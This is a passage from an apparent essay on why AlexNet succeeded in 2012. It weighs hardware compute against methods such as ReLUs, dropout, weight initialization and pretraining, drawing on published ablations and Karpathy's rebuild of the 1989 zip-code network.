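The Bonn laboratory had more cards available than Krizhevsky. A photograph in Scherer and Behnke's paper shows two desktop machines with eight GPUs each and 3,840 cores in all, 16 times as many as in a GTX 285. If they were cards of that type, their combined peak speed was more than five times that of Krizhevsky's pair. The Bonn group planned to use several GPUs at once on high-resolution natural images. Yet Epoch AI estimates that two Bonn networks published in 2010 used 1.5 × 10¹⁵ and 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, over 300 times less than AlexNet. A shortage of chips therefore does not seem to have kept the laboratory from training something like AlexNet.

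### Google's route without GPUs

A large company could train a large network without graphics cards. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network with a billion weights for three days on 1,000 of Google's machines, which had 16,000 processor cores in total. The training data were 10 million unlabeled frames from YouTube videos. They presented the work in 2012, a few months before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest.

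Epoch AI puts the training compute at 6.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about a quarter more than its figure for AlexNet. That difference is well within the margin of error, so the two runs are best treated as about the same size. The estimate equals ten passes through the images at six operations per weight. It implies that each core averaged about 0.14 billion FLOP/s, while one of Krizhevsky's cards achieved 500 billion, so either the estimate is too low or the cores spent nearly all their time waiting.

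The machines inevitably spent some time waiting for one another, because each copy of the network was spread over 169 of them, and five copies trained on different parts of the data while exchanging updates through central servers. Google wrote software called DistBelief to manage this, which Dean, Corrado and colleagues (2012) describe in *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*. A university would have needed similar software to combine its office computers. Thirty of the four-core machines mentioned above would in theory have matched Krizhevsky's two cards, but copying weights between machines was slow. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) notes that copying a gigabyte of weights to another machine takes at least eight seconds over an ordinary network connection. AlexNet's weights would have taken about two seconds. Krizhevsky's training updated them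 after every 128 images, or about 840,000 times in all, so copying them once per update would have added nearly three weeks to the run.

Coates and colleagues, a group at Stanford with one member from Nvidia, repeated the Google experiment on three machines with four gaming GPUs each. Google had used a thousand machines with 16,000 cores in total, which the group wrote was probably more than most deep learning researchers could get. The group's network was slightly larger than Google's, at 1.8 billion weights, and trained in a couple of days. Its best face-detecting neuron was right 88% of the time, compared with about 82% for Google's on a similar test. The reduction from a thousand machines to three is the clearest measure of what GPUs contributed.

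A company with a data center could have trained a network of AlexNet's size without GPUs in about 2012, and perhaps earlier. But only a handful of companies had enough machines, and Google, which had the most, chose a different method. Its network learned its features without labels, as Hinton had recommended. When the team trained it to sort ImageNet pictures into 22,000 categories, it was right 15.8% of the time. This was a 70% relative improvement on the previous record, but it is not comparable with AlexNet's score on 1,000 categories. More computation did not automatically improve the method. Coates and colleagues also trained a network with 11 billion weights, six times as many, and its best neurons were slightly worse at picking out faces, bodies and cats.

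### One affordable run or many

One objection to the computation explanation is that enough computation existed years before 2012. Even by the pessimistic figures, a determined group could have trained AlexNet before then. A month-long run would not have been unusual in 2007. Steinkraus and colleagues mention in 2005 that training a handwriting recognizer took one to three weeks or more, depending on the language, and Raina and colleagues describe runs of several weeks. A company or a supercomputing center could have paid for AlexNet earlier still.

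The usual reply is that AlexNet's design had to be found by trial and error, including the number of layers, the size of the filters and the learning rate. About 66 full-size runs would fit into Krizhevsky's year of tuning, for a total of about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That total is an upper limit for the project if he used only his two GPUs, and it may be a better measure of the computation the discovery required than the 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP listed in tables of training compute.

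If a group needs $n$ full-size runs, one after another, to find settings that work, the project takes $n$ times as long as a single run. With $n = 20$, a number chosen only for illustration, the project would have taken less than four months on Krizhevsky's cards and between five and fourteen months on a pair of 2009 cards. The two-year rule gives 20 months for 2007 and nearly ten years for 2002, though it greatly underestimates the time for 2002. Few doctoral students would start a project that might need ten years to show whether the idea was any good.

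Researchers said at the time that slow training limited what they tried. Le and colleagues wrote that people usually shrank their datasets and networks to finish training in a practical amount of time, and suspected this was part of the reason nobody had found high-level features. Steinkraus and colleagues called training time a "major bottleneck" for improving handwriting recognition.

This reply is limited, though, because trial runs don't all have to happen in sequence. A well-funded laboratory could have bought more cards and tested many settings at once, which is much easier than splitting one network across many machines. Under the two-year rule, matching Krizhevsky's two cards with 2007 hardware would have taken about 11 cards, or less than $6,000 at $500 each. That is a modest sum for a research grant, but less so for a student working at home.

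Trial runs don't all have to be full-size, either. Before he turned to ImageNet, Krizhevsky had already written his GPU code, cuda-convnet, and tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images. Epoch AI estimates that training one of the Toronto group's 2012 networks on CIFAR images took 4.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, under 1% of AlexNet's total. At AlexNet's speed, such a run takes a little over an hour. A group could therefore have settled many questions with short runs and saved the long ones for questions that depended on size.

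The need for trial runs explains well why nobody trained an AlexNet in 2002, when even a single run was impractical, and fairly well why nobody did in 2007, when CUDA had only just come out. It explains much less about the years after 2009. By then two cards could have completed between 17 and 45 full-size runs in a year, and at least one laboratory had 16 cards and working code for convolutional networks. The year in which computation reached the minimum needed, $t_C$, was probably about 2009 for a well-equipped laboratory and a year or two later for a student with two gaming cards.

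However, that date and the other figures here assume that the researcher already had AlexNet's methods. If the sixfold speedup from ReLUs had carried over to the full network, a 2009 laboratory without ReLUs would have needed seven weeks to four months for each run, and could have completed only three to seven runs in a year.

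## Experiments that remove parts of the 2012 network

Some of AlexNet's methods were only one to three years old in 2012. To find out how much the network depended on them, researchers have removed or replaced them one at a time and retrained it, a type of experiment called an ablation. Some parts improve accuracy by less than a percentage point. The effect of others, including ReLUs and dropout, depends heavily on what else is in the network.

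### How the error signal shrinks

The standard neurons of the 1980s saturate, meaning their output levels off when the input is very positive or very negative. The logistic curve levels off at 0 and 1, and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which has the same S shape, levels off at −1 and 1. On the flat parts of either curve, a change in the input hardly changes the output, so backpropagation passes back only a small gradient.

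The simplest case is a network with one neuron per layer. Let $\delta_l$ be the error signal at layer $l$, meaning the rate at which the error changes with that neuron's input $x_l$, and let $\varphi'$ be the slope of the neuron's curve. Backpropagation computes

$$\delta_l=\varphi'(x_l)\,w_{l+1}\,\delta_{l+1},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta_1=\delta_{k+1}\prod_{l=1}^{k}\varphi'(x_l)\,w_{l+1}.$$

AlexNet has eight layers of weights, so its error signal crosses seven layers of neurons on the way down to the first one. With every weight equal to 1, only the slopes matter:

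| Neuron | Slope | Signal left after seven layers |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, at its steepest | 0.25 | 0.00006 |
| Tanh, at its steepest (input 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Tanh, input 1 | 0.42 | 0.002 |
| Tanh, input 2 | 0.07 | 0.000000009 |
| ReLU, any positive input | 1 | 1 |

Even in the best case, the signal at the bottom of the logistic network is 16,000 times weaker than at the top. A higher learning rate would not help much, because a rate large enough for the bottom layer would make the top layer's weights swing wildly.

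Real layers have many neurons, and then the size of the initial weights matters too. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, worked this out for tanh neurons near the middle of their curve, where the slope is close to 1. Each neuron adds up signals from the $n$ neurons above it, weighted at random, so each step down multiplies the variance of the signal by $n\,\mathrm{Var}(W)$. Researchers commonly drew the initial weights evenly from between $-1/\sqrt n$ and $1/\sqrt n$. Such weights have a variance of $1/(3n)$, which gives

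$$n\,\mathrm{Var}(W)=\tfrac13 .$$

Over seven layers, the variance falls by a factor of $3^7=2{,}187$, and the typical size of the signal falls by a factor of 47. Logistic neurons would shrink the signal by at least another factor of four per layer, leaving it at about a millionth of its original size.

The gradient for a weight is the error signal above it multiplied by the output of the neuron below it. In a tanh network with the common initial weights, the outputs shrink on the way up and the error signal shrinks on the way down, so the two effects cancel. Glorot and Bengio found that at the start of training the gradients are therefore about the same size in every layer, with a variance proportional to $[n\,\mathrm{Var}(W)]^d$ in a network of depth $d$. So every layer of the tanh network learns slowly at first, not only the lower ones. Later in training, the gradients come to differ in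 size between layers.

Deep logistic networks also got stuck early in training. In Glorot and Bengio's runs, one with four hidden layers took about 100 rounds of training to escape, and one with five never did. They hypothesized that the top hidden layer's outputs are at first nearly useless for telling the categories apart, so training pushes them toward zero, where they do no harm. Zero is at the flat end of the logistic curve, so the layers below would stop learning while the top hidden layer was stuck there. Tanh networks would not have this problem, because the tanh curve is steepest at zero.

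### The remedies and when they appeared

Glorot and Bengio's remedy was to choose initial weights that keep the multiplying factor near 1. Signals going up call for a variance of $1/n_{\text{in}}$ and signals going down for $1/n_{\text{out}}$, where these are the sizes of the layers below and above. They proposed a compromise:

$$\mathrm{Var}(W)=\frac{2}{n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}}}.$$

They tested it on fully connected networks with five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each. The table gives the percentage of test images that the networks misclassified.

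| Neurons and initial weights | Drawn shapes | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | Small ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, common weights | 82.61 | 2.21 | 57.28 | 70.66 |
| Tanh, common weights | 27.15 | 1.76 | 55.90 | 70.58 |
| Tanh, new weights | 15.60 | 1.64 | 52.92 | 68.57 |

The new weights nearly halved the tanh network's error on the drawn shapes, which a program generated in unlimited numbers, but lowered its error on photographs by two or three percentage points. The ImageNet test used 90,000 tiny gray images in ten categories. The network's error on it was 68.57%, still a poor result, though guessing would have been wrong 90% of the time. Better gradients did little for a fully connected network with so few small images.

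AlexNet did not use this formula. Krizhevsky and colleagues drew the weights in every layer from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01. For the connections between AlexNet's two layers of 4,096 neurons, Glorot and Bengio's formula gives a standard deviation of 0.0156, so AlexNet's weights there had only 41% of the recommended variance. The team also gave many neurons a starting bias of 1 so that their ReLUs would begin with positive inputs. AlexNet trained well from these crude settings, so the 2010 formula cannot explain why deep learning succeeded when it did.

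The ReLU directly addresses the slope problem. Its slope is exactly 1 when the neuron's input is positive, so the error signal passes through undiminished. When the input is negative, the neuron outputs zero. The ReLU also takes less computation because it needs no exponential. *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) cites two earlier uses of such neurons, from 1996 and 1998, both in recurrent networks (networks with loops). Schmidhuber dates them even earlier, to 1969.

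The results that led to the use of ReLUs in image recognition began in 2009, when Jarrett, LeCun and two colleagues reported that the absolute value of tanh worked well on a small photograph collection. Krizhevsky and colleagues argued that this was a different effect from the faster learning they saw with ReLUs, because the main difficulty with so few images was overfitting. In *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Nair and Hinton (2010) used ReLUs in a type of network that learns from unlabeled data and got better features for recognizing objects and faces. A year later, Glorot and colleagues showed that ReLUs also worked in ordinary deep networks trained on labels.

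Speech researchers soon found the same. Maas, Hannun and Ng (2013), in *Rectifier Nonlinearities Improve Neural Network Acoustic Models*, reported that ReLU networks beat networks with S-shaped activation functions on recorded telephone conversations, without pretraining. *On Rectified Linear Units For Speech Processing* describes very deep speech networks that trained successfully from random weights and made fewer errors than logistic networks of the same shape.

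Dropout and data augmentation reduce overfitting, which is a separate problem from the fading signal. Dropout, introduced in 2012, sets each neuron's output in the chosen layers to zero with probability one-half every time the network processes a training image, so no neuron can depend on particular others being active. At test time, all the neurons in those layers are active, and the program halves their outputs to compensate.

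Data augmentation predates the 2012 network. In 2003 Simard, Steinkraus and Platt trained networks on digits that they had stretched and bent to imitate the wobble of a writer's hand, and a convolutional network reached a record error of 0.40% on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training digits. AlexNet's version cropped, mirrored and recolored photographs. This added no training time, because the CPU prepared each batch while the GPUs trained on the previous one.

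### Why pretraining seemed essential, and why it was not

Unsupervised pretraining, the 2006 method, replaces random initial weights with learned ones. Glorot and colleagues used a version that works in three steps:

1. Set a random quarter of each unlabeled image's pixels to zero, and train the first layer, together with a temporary output layer, to restore the original image.
2. Discard the temporary layer, feed the first layer's outputs to a second layer, and train that one in the same way. Repeat for each further layer.
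3. Add an output layer with one neuron per category, and train the whole network on labeled images with backpropagation.

There were good reasons to think that deep networks needed pretraining on unlabeled data. Glorot and Bengio wrote in 2010 that deep networks did not appear to have been trained successfully before 2006, and that every success since then had relied on a new way of initializing or training them. Convolutional networks were the known exception. They also cited experiments in which pretraining still helped with very large training sets, so a shortage of labels did not seem to fully explain the benefit. But in 2007 Bengio and three colleagues got better results than standard training by training a network layer by layer with labels alone, which suggested that unlabeled data was not the crucial part.

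The clearest counterexample came from Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) tested whether deep networks failed under plain backpropagation or just needed more training time. They trained fully connected tanh networks with two to nine hidden layers, starting from random weights, and distorted the MNIST digits anew on every pass so that the same image rarely appeared twice. They used no convolution, ReLUs, dropout or pretraining. Their best network, with five hidden layers and 12 million weights, had an error rate of 0.35%, compared with the previous record of 0.39%, set by a convolutional network with pretraining.

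That run took 114.5 hours on a GTX 280. The card was about 40 times faster than the processor, which would have needed more than six months. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms. Their experiment supports the computation explanation more than any other experiment on training methods does.

They may have had some help from their starting weights, however. They drew them from between −0.05 and 0.05 and used a version of tanh that LeCun had recommended in 1998, whose slope at zero is 1.14. In their network with nine hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, the factor per layer comes to

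$$n\,\mathrm{Var}(W)\,\varphi'(0)^2 = 1{,}000\times\frac{0.05^2}{3}\times 1.14^2\approx 1.1,$$

almost exactly what Glorot and Bengio's analysis calls for. The common weights would have given 0.33 with ordinary tanh. So the experiment shows that pretraining was unnecessary, but it does not show that initial weights were unimportant. It also concerned digits, for which distortion provides an almost endless supply of realistic new examples. Photographs of a thousand kinds of object are harder to fake.

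Glorot and colleagues tested pretraining directly in 2011, with and without ReLUs, in networks with two or three hidden layers. The entries are again test errors in percent.

| Neurons | Pretraining | MNIST (50,000 images) | CIFAR-10 (50,000) | NISTP characters (82 million) | NORB toys (233,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh | Yes | 1.16 | 50.79 | 35.89 | 17.66 |
| Tanh | No | 1.57 | 52.62 | 36.46 | 19.29 |
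| ReLU | Yes | 1.20 | 49.96 | 32.86 | 16.46 |
| ReLU | No | 1.43 | 50.86 | 32.64 | 16.40 |

Pretraining helped the ReLU networks on the two small datasets but made no real difference on the two large ones. It helped the tanh networks on all four. In this experiment, then, plentiful labels made pretraining fully redundant only when the network also used ReLUs. AlexNet used ReLUs and had plentiful labels.

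### What Krizhevsky and colleagues measured

The AlexNet paper reports its own ablations, mostly on images from the 2010 contest. It gives top-1 error, the share of images for which the network's first guess was wrong, and top-5 error. The table shows how many percentage points each part took off the error.

| Part | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wider convolutional layers, on two GPUs instead of one | 1.7 | 1.2 |
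| Averaging predictions over ten crops of each test image | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Response normalization | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Random color shifts in training | over 1 | not given |
| Overlapping pooling | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Response normalization scales down a neuron's output when neurons that detect other features at the same spot are also active. Pooling layers summarize small neighborhoods of outputs, and AlexNet's neighborhoods overlapped by one row or column. The figure for the second GPU's benefit is probably too low, because the one-GPU network kept its last convolutional layer and its fully connected layers at full size.

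Depth also mattered. Removing any one of the middle layers lowered top-1 accuracy by about two percentage points, even though no convolutional layer holds more than 1% of the weights.

On the 2010 images, AlexNet had a top-1 error of 37.5%, 8.2 points lower than the best published result from hand-designed features (45.7%). The effects of the five parts in the table add up to about 6 points. If those effects are additive, a network without any of the five would still have beaten the hand-designed features, but only by about two points. Roughly half of the 6 points came from using more computation, on a wider network and on ten predictions per image, and the rest came from methods.

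The sixfold speedup of ReLUs over tanh was measured differently, by how soon a four-layer network reached 25% training error on CIFAR-10. Krizhevsky and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each version separately, which makes the comparison fair, and they used no regularization. But the result measures only how quickly the network fits its training images, and they did not report how much worse AlexNet itself would have done with tanh.

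The AlexNet paper gives no figure for dropout either, reporting only that the network overfitted substantially without it. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), in which Hinton, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and two colleagues introduced dropout, gives figures for a forerunner of AlexNet. That network's top-1 error on the 2010 images was 48.6% without dropout and 42.4% with it. The record for hand-designed features was 45.7%, so on these numbers the network beat the older methods only with dropout.

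The network without dropout also lacked two fully connected layers and trained for two days instead of four, so some of the 6.2-point difference must come from the extra layers and longer training. It is hard to say what a fair test would have been, though, because a network with those layers and no dropout would have had tens of millions more weights, making it more prone to overfitting.

### A larger set of ablations

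Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas ran the most systematic tests in *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet* (2016). They started from CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet, then cut the input images to 128 by 128 pixels and halved the fully connected layers, which let them train a network in 24 hours on a single GTX 980. They changed one thing at a time, trained on the contest's 1.2 million images, and measured top-1 accuracy on its validation images. Shrinking the images lowered the accuracy of three well-known networks by about six points each but didn't change their ranking, so the small version is a reasonable stand-in for the full-size one.

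| Version of the network | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard, with ReLUs | 47.1% |
| Tanh neurons | 40.1% |
| No activation function | 38.9% |
| Logistic neurons | Never learned |
| Logistic neurons with batch normalization | 47.5% |
| ReLUs with batch normalization | 49.9% |
| All layers half as wide | 41.6% |
| One-third of the training images | 39.3% |

Replacing ReLUs with tanh lowered accuracy by seven points. Halving the width of every layer lowered it less, and discarding two-thirds of the images lowered it only slightly more. More surprisingly, tanh did only slightly better than no activation function.

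The seven-point gap between tanh and ReLUs is probably an overestimate. Mishkin and colleagues trained every version with the same learning rate and number of steps, using settings that came from networks with ReLUs. A researcher in 2012 who had only tanh neurons would have tuned the training to suit them, as Krizhevsky did for his small test. Training for longer might also have closed part of the gap. However, all the networks in these tests started from carefully scaled weights, which should have narrowed the gap by helping tanh more than the weights used in 2012 would have.

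Batch normalization, introduced in 2015, rescales each layer's values during training to keep their average and spread steady. The logistic network never learned without it, but with it beat the standard ReLU version, which did not use batch normalization. When both networks use it, ReLUs are 2.4 points better than logistic neurons. Without it, the network learns only if it uses ReLUs, and this is the result that applies to 2012, when batch normalization did not exist.

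Dropout's benefit also depends on the rest of the network. Mishkin and colleagues removed it in only one test, from a version that used a randomized form of pooling, and accuracy fell from 43.8% to 42.9%. That loss is close to the "about one percent" that Hinton remembers and much smaller than the 6.2-point loss from 2012. But the random pooling probably reduces overfitting too, and the smaller fully connected layers were less prone to it. The true loss for AlexNet is probably between 0.9 and 6.2 points.

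In a later test, pooling without overlap scored 48.4% and overlapping pooling scored 47.1%, reversing a finding from 2012. Krizhevsky and colleagues had compared two versions with outputs of the same size. In the later test, the non-overlapping version produced a larger output, which Mishkin and colleagues think explains its lead. A difference of half a point in a single ablation is therefore weak evidence.

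They also tried several changes at once, including a newer activation function, a different mix of pooling, and a smoother schedule for lowering the learning rate. Together these raised the standard network's accuracy from 47.1% to 53.0%, somewhat less than the sum of the separate gains. The same changes lowered the accuracy of GoogLeNet, a more elaborate network from 2014, from 61.9% to 60.6%. The schedule alone raised the standard network's accuracy by 2.2 points, more than any single method in AlexNet's own table, and it needs no new hardware and hardly any new code.

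### Deep networks with the old neurons

If saturating neurons had been a fundamental obstacle, no choice of starting weights would have rescued them in very deep networks. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, showed that the right choice does. They looked at the matrix that describes how a small change at the input affects the output after $L$ layers:

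$$\mathbf J=\prod_{l=1}^{L}\mathbf D^l\,\mathbf W^l,$$

where $\mathbf W^l$ holds the weights of layer $l$ and $\mathbf D^l$ the slopes of its neurons. It is the many-neuron version of the product at the start of this section. Glorot and Bengio's rule keeps the average stretching of $\mathbf J$ near 1, but an average can hide a lot. A signal may grow enormously in a few directions and die out in all the rest.

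Pennington and colleagues wanted signals to keep their length in every direction. Orthogonal matrices do this because they rotate a signal without stretching it. If the weights start out orthogonal and small enough to keep tanh neurons in the nearly linear middle of their curve, the product of all the layers is close to a pure rotation. ReLUs cannot achieve this because about half of them are off at any time and erase their inputs.

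They trained networks with 200 layers of 400 neurons on CIFAR-10, searched for the best learning rate for each type, and averaged the results over 30 networks. The tanh networks with orthogonal weights learned several orders of magnitude faster than the ReLU networks. Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, extended the method to convolutional networks and trained tanh networks with 10,000 layers. A 50-layer version classified 89.90% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, about the same as the 89% that Krizhevsky and colleagues reached in 2012 with a small ReLU network that used response normalization.

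These results undercut the idea that deep learning had to wait for the ReLU. They are weaker evidence about whether tanh would have served AlexNet equally well, because the ReLU's handicap grows with depth. Pennington and colleagues use a variance to measure how unevenly a network stretches signals. In their theory, this variance equals the number of layers in a ReLU network with orthogonal weights, so it is 25 times smaller with eight layers than with 200. The handicap was therefore small at AlexNet's depth, and using ReLUs meant Krizhevsky didn't have to find exactly the right initial weights. Nobody had published a method for finding those weights for tanh by 2012.

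### How much delay the missing methods would have caused

At a two-year doubling time, the sixfold speedup from ReLUs equals about five years of hardware progress. It equals four years at Schmidhuber's rate and more than six at Epoch AI's rate for all GPUs. If the speedup carried over to AlexNet, and if speed was all that ReLUs contributed, a well-equipped laboratory using tanh neurons would have had to wait until about 2014 to do the training that ReLUs made feasible in 2009.

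ReLUs probably did more than speed up training. In Glorot and colleagues' tests without pretraining, ReLU networks had lower test errors than tanh networks on all four datasets, by as much as 3.8 points. Some of that gap might have remained no matter how long the tanh networks trained.

Ablations can also overstate or understate how much a method mattered in 2012. They overstate its value when the remaining settings were tuned for a network that had it, as in Mishkin and colleagues' tanh test, and understate it when another part of the network has the same effect. For example, ReLUs, well-scaled weights and batch normalization all keep signals from fading, so removing one from a network that has all three can make little difference, although a network with none of them may not train at all.

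A more basic limitation is that an ablation measures how much a method helped, not how early someone could have found it. The result would be the same whether the method was invented in 1970 or 2012. According to Kurenkov, computing power helped bring about some of the better methods.

The size of the experiments gives some support to that view. Glorot and Bengio's networks had about 5 million weights, and they judged each learning rate after 5 million updates of ten examples each. At six operations per weight for each example, that is

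$$5\times10^{6}\times 6\times 5\times10^{7}\approx 1.5\times10^{15}\ \text{FLOP}$$

for one run. The workstation that trained the 1989 digit network would have taken more than 70 years. The graphics card that Raina and colleagues used in 2009 could have done it in under two hours at the speed it reached in their own tests. The 2017 work on orthogonal weights was far more demanding. By the same arithmetic, one of its learning curves, averaged over 30 networks, took about 5.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, more than the whole of AlexNet's training.

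Large datasets also helped researchers find better methods. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a study of what benchmark scores can establish, notes that researchers adopted dropout and batch normalization because they improved results on ImageNet. Such improvements were harder to detect on smaller datasets. On MNIST, the difference between ReLUs and tanh without pretraining was 0.14 percentage points, or 14 digits out of 10,000, and few researchers would have switched activation functions for so small a gain.

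But slow machines and small datasets cannot explain the whole delay. According to Cireşan and colleagues, Hochreiter had described the exponential fading of the error signal by 1991. Glorot and Bengio's formula for the initial weights, which can be derived in a page of algebra without a computer, appeared only 19 years later. One likely reason is that the problem was mild in the networks people had the computing power to train. In a network with three layers of weights, the signal crosses only two layers of neurons, and about a third of it would have survived with tanh neurons and the common initial weights.

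## Experiments that give a 1989 network later methods or more data

Some experiments start from an old network and add later methods or more data. They come closer than ablations, which remove something from a finished network, to showing what researchers of the time could have done if they had known more. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, tried this in a 2022 blog post. He rebuilt the zip code reader from *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989). Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"*, a set of course notebooks based on his post, describes the 1989 network as possibly the first practical one trained entirely by backpropagation.

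Le Cun and colleagues pruned this network to make the 2,578-weight digit reader described earlier. Before pruning, it had 9,760 weights in four layers and was trained on 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. Training took three days on a Sun workstation in 1989 and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop, a speedup of roughly 3,000 times. He also tried an A100, a powerful data center GPU, and found it slower than the laptop. A network this small, trained on one image at a time, leaves most of a GPU idle, so GPUs could only become important once researchers wanted much bigger networks.

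### Adding later methods one at a time

Karpathy kept the network size and the number of images fixed and made the changes in the order shown. Each row includes the changes above it.

| Version | Passes through the images | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1989 | 23 | 0.14% | 5.00% |
| Karpathy's rebuild | 23 | 0.62% | 4.09% |
| Modern loss function | 23 | 0.00% | 4.38% |
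| AdamW optimizer | 23 | 0.00% | 3.59% |
| Shifted images | 60 | 1.70% | 2.19% |
| Dropout, with ReLUs | 80 | 1.47% | 1.59% |

The loss function is the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The 1989 network had a tanh neuron for each digit and used the squared difference between its output $y_k=\tanh(z_k)$ and a target $d_k$ of +1 or −1. The modern version turns the ten values $z_k$ into probabilities $p_k$ and penalizes a low probability for the correct digit $c$:

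$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},\qquad E=-\ln p_c .$$

The two give different error signals at the top of the network:

$$\text{old: }\ \frac{\partial E}{\partial z_k}=(y_k-d_k)(1-y_k^2),\qquad \text{new: }\ \frac{\partial E}{\partial z_k}=p_k-t_k,$$

where $t_k$ is 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others. Suppose the output for the correct digit is −0.99 when it should be +1. The old signal has a size of only 0.04, because the neuron is on the flat part of its curve. The new signal is close to 1 whenever the network gives the correct digit almost no probability. With this change the network learned its training images perfectly, but it did no better on new ones. It was now memorizing.

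AdamW adjusts the step size separately for each weight and shrinks the weights slightly during training, which discourages memorization. The biggest improvement came from randomly shifting each image by up to one pixel horizontally and vertically, which gives nine possible positions for each digit. The last step switched off a quarter of the signals going into the layer with the most weights. Overall, errors on the 2,007 test images fell by about 60%, from 82 to 32.

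Karpathy replaced tanh with ReLUs in the last step because dropout sets signals to zero, which is the middle of tanh's range. The same replacement gave no substantial gain when he made it alone in the original network. This is consistent with signals fading little in such a shallow network, and a researcher who tried ReLUs on it in 1989 would have had little reason to keep them.

The first two changes are too small to interpret. With 2,007 test images and an error of about 4%, chance gives a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. Other people's rebuilds of the 1989 design vary by more than that. raphaelsenn (2025) reported a test error of 4.93% in *LeNet-1*, while *LeCun 1989 CNN*, written without any machine learning library, reached 4.19% after about 27 seconds of training. Both used the same kind of data as Karpathy and no later training methods, so the gap between them comes from chance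 and from details that the 1989 paper left unclear. Only the combined effect of Karpathy's changes, 2.5 points, is clearly larger than that gap.

### Adding more images

Karpathy then gave the network 50,000 training images, about seven times as many.

| Test error | 7,291 images | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 4.09% | 2.74% |
| Later methods | 1.59% | 1.25% |

More data alone removed about a third of the errors. Once the later methods were in place, more data lowered the error rate by only another 0.34 percentage points, or about seven misclassified digits. The two kinds of improvement overlap because shifted images and dropout help partly by making up for too few examples.

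More data usually helps more than this. Daniel Keysers's *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition* (2007) cites an estimate that using ten times as many training images roughly halves the error in character recognition. By that rule, seven times as many should have lowered the error from 4.09% to about 2.3%. The network was probably too small. Its training error rose from 0.62% to 2.03%, so it could no longer fit all the images. To get the full benefit of the extra data, Karpathy would have needed a bigger network and therefore more computation.

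### What the improvements would have cost in 1989

The later methods made the network slower to train, but no slower at recognizing digits once trained. Karpathy estimated that training with all of them would have taken almost 12 days on the 1989 workstation instead of three. The additional passes helped in combination with the new methods, but training the original setup for longer did not improve it much.

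The data test used about 30 times as much computation as the baseline. Karpathy ran 100 passes through 50,000 images, which is 5 million training steps compared with about 168,000 for the baseline. At the 1989 speed, that would have taken about three months. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of more data from the effect of more computation as cleanly as the table suggests. Fewer passes may have been enough, but Karpathy did not report how few.

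These longer training times weaken the idea that the methods were a substitute for computation. ReLUs saved computation in Krizhevsky's small test, but here shifted images and dropout used more computation to learn more from the same photographs of digits. Still, a 12-day run was feasible in 1989. The Bell Labs group could have shifted its images by a pixel and trained for about eight days, but it had no evidence that this was worth doing.

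After these changes, Karpathy found no more easy improvements. Weight normalization, another later method, helped little, and a miniature vision Transformer (a newer type of network) did worse than the convolutional network of about the same size. He concluded that further gains would probably have required a larger network, and that in 1989, even with his knowledge of later methods, he would eventually have stopped making progress without a bigger computer.

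### Whether the gains would carry over to the real postal digits

Karpathy believed the original postal digits were lost, so he imitated them by shrinking MNIST digits to 16 by 16 pixels. Those images may still exist. Stanford hosts a set with the original counts of 7,291 training and 2,007 test images and thanks LeCun for providing it, although the images may have been processed slightly differently.

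The postal digits are harder to read than those in MNIST. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Hardt and Recht, people can recognize essentially all the MNIST digits, but a noticeable share of the postal ones look unreadable. *Human Performance on the USPS Database* (2007) found that people misread 2.37% of the postal test digits, excluding four with wrong labels. Keysers gives an estimate of about 0.2% for people on MNIST. Karpathy's 1.59% error rate would be lower than the human rate on the postal digits, so it is doubtful that his full gain would carry over to them.

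The 1989 results support the same conclusion. Le Cun and colleagues' pruned network made all of its test mistakes on handwritten digits, an error rate of about 4.6% on those digits. They attributed about half of the mistakes to digits that had been badly cut out of the zip code and another quarter to wrong labels, which better training can do little about.

The tutorial *LeNet-1 with Keras (and PyTorch)* uses the postal digits themselves to partly check Karpathy's results. It trains a larger version of the 1989 network, with about 47,000 weights, using ReLUs, the modern loss function and Adam, which is closely related to AdamW. It does not use dropout or altered images. After 30 passes the network had learned nearly all its training images and misclassified 4.2% of the test images, compared with 5.0% in 1989. That is a small gain for five times as many weights and three later methods, and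 it agrees with Karpathy's finding that most of the improvement came from the steps that reduce memorization. Nobody seems to have published a test of all of Karpathy's changes on the postal images.

### The Bell Labs group's own larger networks

LeCun's group ran its own version of this experiment in the 1990s, adding data and making the networks larger but keeping the old kind of neuron. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) reports the results. The group trained all these networks on the 60,000 MNIST images.

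| Network | Weights | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | about 2,600 | 1.7% |
| LeNet-4 | about 17,000 | 1.1% |
| LeNet-5 | 60,000 | 0.95% |
| LeNet-5, with 540,000 distorted copies added | 60,000 | 0.8% |

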